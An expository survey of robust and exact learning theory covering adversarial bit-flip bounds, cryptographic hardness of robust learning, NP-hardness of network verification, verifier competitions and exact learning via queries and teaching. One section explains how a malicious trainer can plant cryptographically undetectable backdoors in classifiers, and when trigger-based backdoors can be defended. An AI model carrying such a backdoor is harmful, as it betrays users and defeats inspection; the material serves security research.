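A rule can be extremely sensitive to its input and still be easy to learn robustly, as parities are. Flipping any bit that a parity depends on always changes its value, whereas most flips don't change the value of a long conjunction. Conjunctions are hard to learn robustly because many of them differ only on inputs that almost never appear among random examples, and the adversary can deliberately move an input there.

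### How far a small error reaches

The threshold for conjunctions concerns what a learner can find out. Diochnos and colleagues asked a question that does not involve learning. If a classifier and the target disagree on 1% of the cube, for whatever reason, how many bits must an adversary flip to move half of all inputs into that 1%?

The answer depends on the shape of the set of wrong inputs. An adversary with r flips succeeds from every input within distance r of the set, so the defender wants as few inputs as possible within that distance. Harper and Nigmatullin proved in the 1960s that, among sets of a given size in the cube, Hamming balls expand the least. This is an isoperimetric inequality, like the fact that a disc has the shortest boundary for its area in the plane. In the 4-bit cube, 0000 and its four neighbours form a ball of five strings, and one flip extends it to 11 of the 16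 strings. The four strings that begin with 00 form a smaller set, but one flip extends it to 12.

The defender's best case is therefore an error set shaped like a ball, for example the inputs with the fewest ones. Flipping r bits extends the set "at most k ones" to "at most k + r ones". The number of ones in a random n-bit string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n it is approximately normal. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. To reach the error set from half of all inputs, the adversary has to cover that distance, which is 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n flips. In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes at most about

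r ≈ (√n/2) × (Φ^−1(μ′) − Φ^−1(μ))

flips, where Φ^−1(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

For 10,000-bit inputs the standard deviation is 50, so 117 flips, or 1.2% of the bits, raise the error from 1% to 50%. Another 117 flips raise it to 99%. For million-bit inputs, 1,170 flips, or only 0.12% of the bits, raise the error from 1% to 50%. These figures use the normal approximation. Diochnos and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker bound, 1.52√n, which holds for every n and gives 152 flips at 10,000 bits.

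The choice of bits is essential. Flipping 117 bits at random positions in a uniform input produces another uniform input, on which the classifier still errs with probability 1%. A developer who tests the classifier on randomly corrupted inputs would see no change in its error rate.

Reducing the initial error helps surprisingly little. If the error is one in a million, Φ^−1(μ) is about −4.75, and the adversary needs 4.75 × 50, or about 238 flips. If it is one in a trillion, the adversary needs about 352. A ten-thousandfold reduction in error thus roughly doubles the number of flips needed, and a further millionfold reduction increases it by less than half.

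At the extreme, a classifier could be wrong on just one of the 2^10,000 inputs. An adversary who can flip 5,000 bits could then reach that input from half of all inputs. The theorem assumes an initial error above zero, so it does not apply to exact learning, which leaves no errors for the adversary to reach.

The figure of 117 flips is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the errors form a ball, the arrangement that suits the defender best. Errors that come from a missing or superfluous condition in a rule spread much faster with each flip. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when seven particular bits are all 1, which is the case for 0.8% of inputs. Half of all inputs have at least four of those bits set to 1, so three flips raise the error to 50%, however long the input is. In the 1,000-bit example, 30 flips raised the error from less than 10^−18 to 55%, whereas the isoperimetric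 inequality alone would have guaranteed the adversary success on only a few inputs in a trillion.

The theorem shows that the damaging flips exist but does not give the adversary an efficient way to find them. Diochnos and colleagues also caution that the theorem covers only the uniform distribution, not the distributions that produce images or voices.

### Errors that stay contained

If a classifier's errors have a simple structure and a small enough total probability, an adversary who can flip only logarithmically many bits may be unable to reach them from a typical input. Gourdeau and colleagues used this argument to extend the positive result from conjunctions to decision lists.

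A decision list is a chain of tests in which the first test that applies determines the label. For example, a spam filter might output 1 if an email contains both "invoice" and "urgent", otherwise 0 if it contains "meeting", and otherwise 1. In a k-decision list, each test checks at most k bits. Every monotone conjunction is a 1-decision list that checks the required bits in turn, outputs 0 at the first one that is 0, and outputs 1 if none is. The exponential lower bound for conjunctions therefore also applies to decision lists. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for every fixed k, a learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn k-decision lists that withstand log n flipped bits under log-Lipschitz distributions.

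The argument is simplest for k = 1 and uniform inputs. If two such lists disagree with probability below 4^−d, they agree on every input for which both lists reach an output within their first d tests. To cause a mistake, an adversary must therefore get the input past the first d tests in at least one of the lists. This means setting d particular bits to the values that make all those tests fail, which takes about d/2 flips from a typical input. If d is a large enough multiple of log n, this is more flips than the adversary is allowed. The learner only needs an average error below 4^−d. When d is proportional to log n, this bound is one over a polynomial in n, so an ordinary learner can reach it with polynomially many examples.

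For larger k, the proof describes the inputs on which hypothesis and target disagree by a collection of formulas, each a set of clauses that must all hold. If a formula contains many clauses that share no bits, the adversary has to satisfy each of them separately, and a typical input is too far from satisfying them all. Otherwise, the proof takes a largest collection of such clauses and considers every possible setting of their bits. Each setting shortens every remaining clause to at most k − 1 bits, and the argument repeats with the shorter clauses.

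Each round greatly increases the number of examples needed. With uniform inputs and clauses of three bits, the constants in the proof require an average error below n^−32,768. For inputs of up to about 600,000 bits, that is less than the probability of a single input, so the learner must be correct on every input to meet the requirement. Better proofs may relax it, and for some kinds of list Gourdeau gives arguments that require fewer examples. The general theorem currently shows that the number of examples is polynomial in n, but not that it is small enough to be practical.

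All of these proofs use an ordinary learner and require higher accuracy from it. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether every learner that achieves low average error with polynomially many examples is also robust against log n flips under the uniform distribution. Every class examined up to their paper suggested that the answer is yes, but they had no general proof.

### What a learner gains by asking

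The lower bounds above apply to learners that receive only random examples. The conjunction problem becomes easy with membership queries. The learner starts with the string of all ones, which has label 1, and sets one bit at a time to 0. If the label changes, that bit belongs to the target. With 1,000 bits, the learner can identify the 60-bit target exactly in 1,000 queries, whereas a billion random examples are almost never enough.

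However, someone has to answer the queries, and some may be about inputs that make no sense. Baum and Lang found that people often could not recognise the handwritten characters a learning algorithm had constructed as queries, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) recall in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* A natural compromise is a local membership query, which asks only about inputs close to a training example.

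The compromise does not remove the threshold for conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that under the uniform distribution, the total number of examples and local queries must grow exponentially with the adversary's budget. The 60-bit example suggests why. A typical training input has about 500 zeros, about 30 of them in the target's bits. The adversary knows the target and can change 30 bits. A learner that can also change 30 bits, but doesn't know the target, would have to pick exactly those 30 to get the answer 1, and almost every other choice yields another uninformative 0.

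A local equivalence query gives the learner stronger help. The learner submits its current hypothesis and a training input x. It receives either confirmation that the hypothesis matches the target on every input within distance λ of x, or a counterexample within that distance. If λ equals n, the query covers the whole cube and is an ordinary equivalence query.

How much this helps depends on how the query radius λ compares with the budget ρ. If λ is smaller than ρ, even by one, distribution-free robust learning remains impossible for monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them, no matter how large the sample is. For example, let the query radius be 1 and the budget 2, and let every input in the data begin with 000. One possible target rule outputs 1 exactly when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and another does so exactly when bits 1 and 3 are both 1. Both rules output 0 on every input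 within one flip of the data, so examples and queries can't distinguish them. But if an adversary flips bits 1 and 2, the first rule outputs 1 and the second still outputs 0.

If λ equals ρ, many classes become learnable under any distribution. The learner queries the ball around each training input and corrects its hypothesis after every counterexample until none remain. For monotone conjunctions, the learner can again start with the hypothesis that requires all n bits. It never drops a bit that the target requires, so every counterexample is an input with label 1 that the hypothesis labels 0. Each correction removes at least one unneeded bit, so there are at most n counterexamples.

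The resulting hypothesis is correct on every ball in the sample, so the argument that bounds average error for a finite class also bounds robust error, with balls in place of single inputs. On 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples and at most 1,000 counterexamples are therefore enough to bring the robust error to 1% with 99% probability. This holds for any distribution and budget, as long as the queries cover the same distance as the adversary. With random examples alone, a budget of 30 flips raised the requirement to about 4 × 10^17 uniform examples.

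For other classes, Gourdeau and colleagues bound the number of queries using results from online learning on how many mistakes a learner makes when it is corrected after each one. This gives guarantees for linear classifiers on the cube. With real-valued inputs, the number of queries for linear classifiers has no general limit, because the adversary can keep producing counterexamples closer to the boundary. The guarantee holds again if the adversary has limited precision.

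A developer could approximate local equivalence queries by running a program that searches for misclassified inputs near each training example. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this amounts to a form of adversarial training, in which developers add misclassified inputs to the training data. Such a program can supply counterexamples if someone knows the correct labels of the altered inputs. It is much harder to confirm that no counterexamples exist, which the proof also requires. A ball of radius 30 around a 1,000-bit input contains more than 10^57 other inputs, and merely failing to find an error among them does not prove that all are classified correctly.

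## The view that correctness is out of computational reach

Even when the examples determine the right rule, a learner still has to find it, and someone has to check that the result is correct. More data helps with neither task. Most cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find certain rules, even though a few hundred examples are enough to identify them. Checking is hard because a small neural network can encode a logical puzzle, and deciding whether that network ever makes a mistake then requires solving the puzzle.

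Both results concern the worst case and depend on unproven assumptions. In practice, programs called verifiers prove properties of many trained networks, mostly for small regions of inputs. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

### Rules that the data determine but nobody can find

Suppose the target encrypts its 100-bit input with a secret 100-bit key and outputs the first bit of the result. Two different keys typically give different outputs on about half of all inputs, so about 107 random examples are enough to identify the right key. The same number is enough to identify a parity rule, which a learner can find by solving linear equations in about a million steps. For a good cipher, the labels look random to anyone without the key, and no known method of finding it is much faster than trying all 2^100 keys, which is as impractical as testing every 100-bit input.

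In their 2019 paper on robust classification, Gourdeau and colleagues showed how to turn any class that is hard to learn in this way into a task where low average error is trivial to achieve but low robust error is computationally infeasible. They repeat every bit of the input 2k + 1 times, where k is the number of bits the adversary may flip, and add the correct label as a last bit. With k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new target takes a majority vote in each block to recover the original input, applies the original rule to it, and ignores the last bit.

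A learner that needs only a low average error can return the rule "output the last bit", which is right on every input in the data. The adversary can make this rule wrong on every input by flipping the last bit, so the rule's robust error is 1. The adversary cannot change the target's label, because k flips cannot change the majority in a block of 2k + 1, so the result holds under both the exact and the constant definition of robust error.

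Now suppose that someone had an efficient robust learner for the new task. That person could use it to learn the original rule as follows:

1. Take ordinary labelled examples of the original rule, repeat their bits, add their labels, and give them to the robust learner.
2. To classify a new input, whose label is unknown, repeat its bits and choose the last bit by tossing a coin.
3. Run the learned hypothesis on the result.

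If the coin gives the wrong label, the string is one bit flip away from a correctly encoded input. A robust hypothesis also classifies that string correctly, for all but a small fraction of inputs. An efficient robust learner would therefore let the procedure learn the original rule efficiently. If no efficient algorithm can learn that rule, no efficient robust learner exists.

A learner with unlimited time could identify the key from the 107 examples and take a majority vote before applying the rule, and the resulting hypothesis would withstand all k flips. The number of examples does not depend on k. With ten flips and 100 original bits, the new inputs have 2,101 bits, so the adversary can change about half a percent of the bits. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code protects the original input with less repetition. For ten flips, such a code would need fewer than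 200 bits, and the adversary could change more than 5% of them.

Membership queries made long conjunctions easy to learn, but they do not help if the original class is hard to learn even with queries. A secure cipher is hard to learn in this way, because designers require it to withstand an attacker who can choose inputs and see the results.

The proof assumes only that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. This is true if there are one-way functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot efficiently invert. Most modern cryptography depends on them. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is also an open problem.

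The reduction only transfers hardness from one task to another. If the original rule is a monotone conjunction, a learner that takes majority votes and ignores the last bit will easily learn the new task robustly. Real inputs do not carry their own labels, but they may contain a feature that predicts the label very well and that an adversary can easily change, such as the sender's name on a spam email. A learner that relies on this feature will look excellent in tests, but it may face a much harder problem without the feature.

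The idea of writing the label into the input came from earlier work by Bubeck and others. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed two tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find one. In both tasks, a simple linear classifier still achieves a low average error.

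The proof for one of these tasks needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as how often a given bit agrees with the label. Many common training methods are of this kind, including versions of gradient descent. The restriction matters because solving linear equations, which is not a statistical query method, quickly identifies parity rules, and no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them. The proof for the other task covers all efficient algorithms but assumes that factoring large numbers is hard.

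*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) extended this to larger perturbations. One of its constructions assumes only that one-way functions exist. Another assumes that it is hard to learn a parity rule when a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong at random. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a few hundred examples still determine the rule, but solving linear equations no longer finds it, and the best known algorithms take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. In a third construction, which assumes that some functions are hard to compute even on average inputs, every robust classifier for the task takes too long to run.

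They also proved a partial converse, that tasks of this hard kind yield new one-way functions. The "win-win" in the title means that either efficient robust learning is possible or cryptographers gain a new tool.

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, unlimited running time may not be enough either. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) constructed classes that a program can learn in the ordinary sense and an idealised learner can learn robustly, but that no program can learn robustly. This cannot happen on the Boolean cube, which is finite, so a program can in principle try every rule on every input. But the program must still determine whether each candidate rule makes a mistake near a training example, which is itself a hard problem.

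### A formula in the form of a network

Consider the following logical formula on three bits, where each bracket is called a clause:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

Of the eight possible inputs, only 010 and 101 make all three clauses true. A small network can compute the formula with ReLUs, units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

u₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

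u₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₃)

u₃ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

y = max(0, 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃)

Each of the units u₁, u₂ and u₃ outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y is therefore 1 on 010 and 101, and 0 on the other six inputs.

Suppose an output of 1 is always a mistake, for example because it opens a valve that should stay shut. The bad inputs are then exactly those that satisfy the formula. The same construction turns any formula made of clauses into a network with one unit per clause and an output unit. A fast method for deciding whether a network has a bad input would therefore also decide whether a formula has a satisfying input.

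The question about formulas is NP-complete when each clause has up to three variables, so it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and if P ≠ NP, none exists. The question about networks is NP-complete too, since running the network once is enough to confirm a bad input.

Counting the bad inputs is harder than deciding whether one exists. Their number divided by 2^n is the network's exact average error on uniform inputs. Counting them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of problems that ask for the number of solutions. The three-clause formula has at most two variables per clause. For formulas of this kind, an algorithm can quickly decide whether a satisfying input exists, but Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying inputs is #P-hard. Random tests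 can estimate the fraction of bad inputs, but they cannot show that it is zero.

Considering only inputs near a typical one does not make the problem easier in general. If a network reads 10,000 bits and encodes a formula on 100 of them, an adversary who can flip 100 bits can reach every setting of those 100 from any starting input. Checking every input within 100 flips, or 1% of the input length, is then as hard as the question about the formula. The problem is always manageable only when the number of allowed flips is very small, because a tester can then try every input within reach.

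Practical networks usually take real numbers as inputs, and the formula network can give wrong results on these. If all three inputs are 1/2, then u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all 0 and y is 1, although 1/2 is not a truth value. Setting every input to 1/2 would appear to satisfy any formula whose clauses all have at least two variables. We can fix this by adding two ReLUs per variable that compute the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. A bad input must then make y equal to 1 and all these distances equal to 0. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs as well.

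The problem stays in NP because each ReLU has only two states, on (it passes on its sum) and off (it outputs 0). Once all the states are fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can search quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90.

Restricting everything to bits removes the rounding errors of real arithmetic, but the problem remains hard. The formula network's inputs and unit outputs are bits, and its weights are all 1, 0 or −1. Binarized networks, whose weights or unit outputs take only two values, come close to this in practice. When both are binary, each unit counts the inputs that match their weights and compares the total with a threshold. A formula of moderate size can express that, so engineers can translate the network into a formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that satisfy the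 formula.

SAT solvers often succeed, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and a proof can cover many inputs at once. In a formula with 100 variables, setting three bits so that a clause is false settles 2^97 inputs in one step, because the output is 0 for every setting of the other 97 bits.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

The formula network shows that bad inputs can be hard to find. A trained network is unlikely to contain a difficult puzzle by accident, but someone could put one there on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. They proved that a malicious firm can deliver a classifier with a hidden fault, or backdoor. The firm can then change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

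If secure digital signatures exist, someone can build a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one just by running it. For certain kinds of network, even an inspector who can read all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. This stronger result assumes that a problem about high-dimensional lattices is hard, an assumption that much recent cryptography also depends on.

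Under the theorem, an efficient inspection cannot distinguish an honest developer's network from the faulty one, so if it approves the honest network, it must also approve the faulty one. A verifier that never approves a faulty network must therefore reject the honest one too, or run for an impractically long time, even if the honest network is robust.

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) replied by asking which classes of function can be defended. In their setting, the attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same on almost all others. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, not find it in advance. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick an input where the defender is weak.

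Under these conditions, the defender can protect any efficiently learnable class. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on them, and compares the two functions on each new input. Because the copy has a low average error and the trigger is random, the copy is almost certainly right on the trigger, so its disagreement with the suspect function reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues showed that defending is strictly easier than learning for small decision trees. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they proved that efficient defence is impossible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exists.

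Large neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so no defence works for every network. It is not known whether the networks that ordinary training produces belong to a smaller class that can be defended. The defence also depends heavily on the trigger being random, so it offers no protection against the attack of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the firm can turn any input into a trigger.

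### What verifiers can prove

Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation starts from a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount, and computes a range that contains every possible value of each unit. If the range for the output excludes the bad values, the property holds for the whole region. Otherwise, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, for example by assuming first that a certain ReLU is on and then that it is off, and computes tighter ranges for each. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every split.

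Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition that runs every tool on rented servers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions, and the time limit averaged about 140 seconds per question. Six of the benchmarks illustrate the range.

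| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same label for every point in a box around reworded versions of a sentence | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice obeys stated rules across ranges of aircraft states | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
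| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same label under small pixel changes | 480 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label under small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when between one and all pixels change slightly | 20 minutes on average |

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for 2025. In the regular track, whose networks had between about a hundred and 68 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, proving the property in 1,493 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,082, with no wrong answers. These figures exclude the transformers, the traffic-sign classifiers and VGGNet-16,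 which were in a separate track that year.

The parameter counts make verification look more powerful than it is. Verification difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and on how many ReLUs can be either on or off within it. Changing a single pixel in an input to VGGNet-16 barely affects most of the network's behaviour, so its 138 million parameters matter less than one might expect. Benchmark designers also simplify networks to suit the verifiers. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

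Most of the image questions use the constant-in-the-ball definition, so a positive answer covers only one small region around one image. To estimate how often such proofs succeed on new images, a developer still has to test a sample of them.

One benchmark does cover every input. The verifier must prove that networks that monitor control systems satisfy two safety properties throughout a bounded space of possible states. One property is that a system that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the states have two to six dimensions, whereas even a tiny image has far more pixels than that.

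The competition also shows what happens when a tool searches for errors without proving their absence. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, looks for extreme values near the best samples, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its developer calls these positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the tool gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the exact condition by up to a millionth, the number rose to 437, compared with 1,057 correct answers.

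Tools that do attempt proofs can have bugs. Under the stricter rule, NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. To catch such errors, the organisers include problems with known answers. For one benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generates 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and uses the construction from formulas to turn each into a ReLU network. Another benchmark contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard search methods rarely find. Such checks matter more as verifiers become easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, over two months, largely by directing an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

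Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision, so rounding may make a proof about the mathematical network fail for the program that a developer deploys. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that caused a mistake on one machine and none on another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that under their stricter rules for 2026, the verdict in such cases is reproducible but still depends on the software that runs the network. A longer-term goal, according to Kaulen and colleagues, is to require verifiers to output proofs that a simpler program could check. This would guard against bugs in the verifier, but the proofs would also have to account for rounding.

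Verifiers are getting faster. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues present an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a region already proved safe. They report that it cuts the running time by more than half for one type of control problem. But if each additional undecided ReLU doubles the work, a verifier that is twice as fast can handle only one more in the same time.

### Networks made easy to check

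The hardness theorems concern arbitrary networks, but a developer can choose which network to use. The same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how a network computes it. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University demonstrated this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the input region being verified needs no case split. Relusplitter replaces such stable units with unstable ones, so the verifier has more cases to consider.

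Developers can also make networks that are easier to verify. Some choose an architecture such as the two-level lattice network, whose structure allows fast verification algorithms. The competition includes some of these networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Other developers change the training. In interval bound propagation, the training program computes the range of possible outputs for a region around each example and penalises the network if the range includes a wrong answer, so the network learns weights for which simple bounds are enough to verify it.

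Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested recent methods for such certified training. He used them to train six image classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. It left only 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or about 5%.

One of these networks correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could cause an error. It ran out of time on 6.6%. For the other correctly classified images, about 11% of the total, it found an adversarial example, so real errors were more common than undecided cases.

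A wider version of the same network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60.3% and the share of timeouts rose to 14.3%. With a larger permitted change of 8/255, the original design classified only 57.2% of the images correctly and had a proof for 35.5%, although the verifier timed out on just 1.3%. Ordinary training produces networks that classify more than 95% of the same images correctly, so developers who want a robust, checkable network currently have to give up much of that accuracy.

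## The view that exact learning is possible for tasks with rules

For a sum, a tax bill or a logical deduction, known rules determine the correct answer for every well-formed input. No such rules exist for labeling photographs, so the developer of an image classifier has only examples to go by. György and colleagues argue that exactness is attainable for tasks with known rules and that developers should aim for it. Their lower bounds apply to learners that receive random examples of inputs and labels. Queries, examples chosen by a teacher, and step-by-step demonstrations of the procedure can each allow a learner to find a rule that is right on every input, in some cases for numbers of any length.

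### The case for aiming at exactness

György and colleagues do not consider exact learning fanciful, because conventional software already deduces without error if its programmers make no mistakes. With exactness, designers would also not have to decide which failures are acceptable. The researchers concede that exactness is unattainable when only data define the right answer, as in speech recognition.

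Most of the failures that György and colleagues cite come from language models that are now old. Models made mistakes in counting, in shift ciphers (which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet), and in word problems that need only small sums and an understanding of family relations. GPT-4 solved 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems. We can infer little about the models of 2026 from these results, and György and colleagues note that newer models often no longer have the reported problems. They base their argument on the pattern that people then find new problems of the same kind.

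The more recent evidence is mixed. All ten open-source models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 became less accurate as simple addition problems got longer. But Papazov and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, write the eight correctness proofs in their paper, then verified the arguments themselves because they couldn't assume the model was exact. The proofs show that the model has clearly moved beyond the failures of GPT-4, but they don't show that it is exact.

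György and colleagues also consider whether current methods might be enough, since developers keep finding failures and adding training data, and this may eventually remove every mistake that matters in practice. György and colleagues accept that this is possible, but answer that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, especially as people give these systems more autonomy. This is a good reason to want exactness, but it is not evidence that current training cannot reach it.

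Another objection is that nobody could confirm that a learner is exact. Even for a network that compares two m-bit numbers, a tester might have to try all 2^(2m) inputs. György and colleagues reply that building an exact learner and verifying one are separate goals, and that developers may find designs that make verification easier. This is a fair reply for research, but a user who needs a guarantee needs both an exact learner and a way to verify it.

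A developer could also leave the reasoning to a conventional solver and train a model only to translate ordinary language into the solver's formal notation. The translation then has to be exact. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that did not.

### Learning by asking

Dana Angluin set out the standard model of exact learning in 1988. The learner knows a concept class that contains the target and must identify the target using two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the label of a chosen input, and an equivalence query asks for an input on which the learner's hypothesis is wrong. Angluin called the source of the answers a minimally adequate teacher because it answers truthfully but does not try to help.

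Monotone conjunctions show how much a learner gains by choosing its own inputs. Suppose there are four bits and the target outputs 1 when bits 1 and 3 are both 1. The learner knows that 1111 has label 1, since every monotone conjunction outputs 1 there. It then switches off one bit at a time:

- 0111 has label 0, so the target requires bit 1.
- 1011 has label 1, so the target does not require bit 2.
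- 1101 has label 0, so the target requires bit 3.
- 1110 has label 1, so the target does not require bit 4.

On n bits, this method always identifies the target conjunction in n queries. No method can guarantee to do it in fewer, because q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q rules and there are 2^n monotone conjunctions. For 100 bits, this method needs 100 queries, while a passive learner needs 2^99 or more uniformly random examples.

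Queries don't always help this much. Suppose the target outputs 1 on a single unknown n-bit input and 0 everywhere else. Each query about a wrong input returns 0 and eliminates only that candidate. In the worst case the learner must eliminate all but one candidate, which takes 2^n − 1 queries. That is seven queries for three bits, but about 1.27 × 10^30 for 100 bits.

There are 2^n rules of this kind, as many as there are monotone conjunctions. A well-chosen membership query eliminates half the candidate conjunctions, because half of all conjunctions require any given bit, but no membership query splits the single-input rules so evenly.

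A single equivalence query solves the lock problem if the learner may propose the rule "always 0", because the only counterexample is the input it is looking for. But "always 0" is not in the concept class. If the learner may propose only rules from the class, it has to guess a particular input each time. An unhelpful teacher can return the guessed input as the counterexample, which shows only that the guess was wrong. The learner may then need 2^n − 1 guesses again.

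A learner that may propose any rule can keep a list of all rules that fit the answers so far and propose their majority vote, which labels each input as most of the listed rules do. Each counterexample eliminates at least half the list. For a class of |H| rules, the learner therefore receives at most log₂|H| counterexamples, or 100 for monotone conjunctions on 100 bits. However, computing the vote may take very long, and the teacher must find a counterexample whenever one exists, which is a hard computational problem in general.

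### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the target can give the learner a teaching set without waiting for questions. A teaching set is a collection of labelled examples from which a particular learner will return exactly the target. György and colleagues proved that at most 2d + 2 examples are enough to teach the maximum-margin classifier any linear rule on d bits.

The proof begins with a maximum-margin classifier trained on the whole cube, which therefore gets every label right. Its weight vector is the shortest for which every input with label 1 scores at least a fixed amount more than every input with label 0. This vector is a sum of positive multiples of differences, each a support vector with label 1 minus one with label 0. By a theorem of Carathéodory, d + 1 of these differences are enough to form the same vector. Each difference involves two inputs, so at most 2d + 2 inputs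 determine the weight vector, and training on those alone gives the same classifier.

For a conjunction, the set of examples can be much smaller. Suppose the target requires 60 particular bits out of 1,000. The teacher sends the string of all ones, labeled 1, and the 60 strings in which the only 0 is at a required bit, labeled 0. Each of these 60 strings, paired with the all-ones string, forces one required bit to have at least a certain weight. The shortest weight vector gives the 60 required bits exactly that weight and every other bit zero, and the boundary lies halfway between 59 and 60 required ones. The classifier is correct on all 2^1,000 inputs after 61 examples, compared with the general limit of 2,002.

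The usual procedure for learning conjunctions would fail on the same 61 examples. It drops a bit only if that bit is 0 in some example with label 1. The only example with label 1 is all ones, so the procedure drops nothing and returns the conjunction of all 1,000 bits. It would learn the correct conjunction from a single example, the string that is 1 on the 60 required bits and 0 elsewhere. The maximum-margin classifier could not learn from that example alone, because it needs examples with both labels to place a boundary.

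This dependence on the learner limits what teaching can do for neural networks. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to perform very poorly on a set designed for the maximum-margin classifier, because the network's symmetries leave too many other rules it could learn. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. At the extreme, a learner with no preference among all the rules on the cube has to see every input. Language models are also difficult to teach because they have to learn the language as well as the rule, and the teacher controls only part of their training data.

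### Networks that learn one step at a time

Another way to help a learner is to show it how to reach the answer. György and colleagues tried this with a small transformer on logic problems, such as deciding whether someone is grumpy given the fact "frail" and the rule "if frail then grumpy". Earlier researchers had trained a network to answer such problems directly. It was nearly perfect on problems from the generator that produced its training data but did badly on problems from another generator, although both generators can produce the same range of problems. György and colleagues instead trained their transformer to write out each deduction before answering. Its accuracy was 100% on test problems from the generator used in training and 99.9% on problems from the other, which is a great improvement but still not exact.

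Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved exactness in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* by breaking the procedure into much smaller pieces. Their networks learn a single round of binary addition or multiplication, which an ordinary program loop then repeats.

Binary addition can be done in rounds that treat each column separately. If exactly one of the two bits in a column is 1, the column keeps a 1. If both are 1, it keeps a 0 and sends a carry to the next column. To add 3 and 1, written 011 and 001, the first round leaves 010 with a carry of 010. The second leaves 000 with a carry of 100, and the third leaves 100, which is 4.

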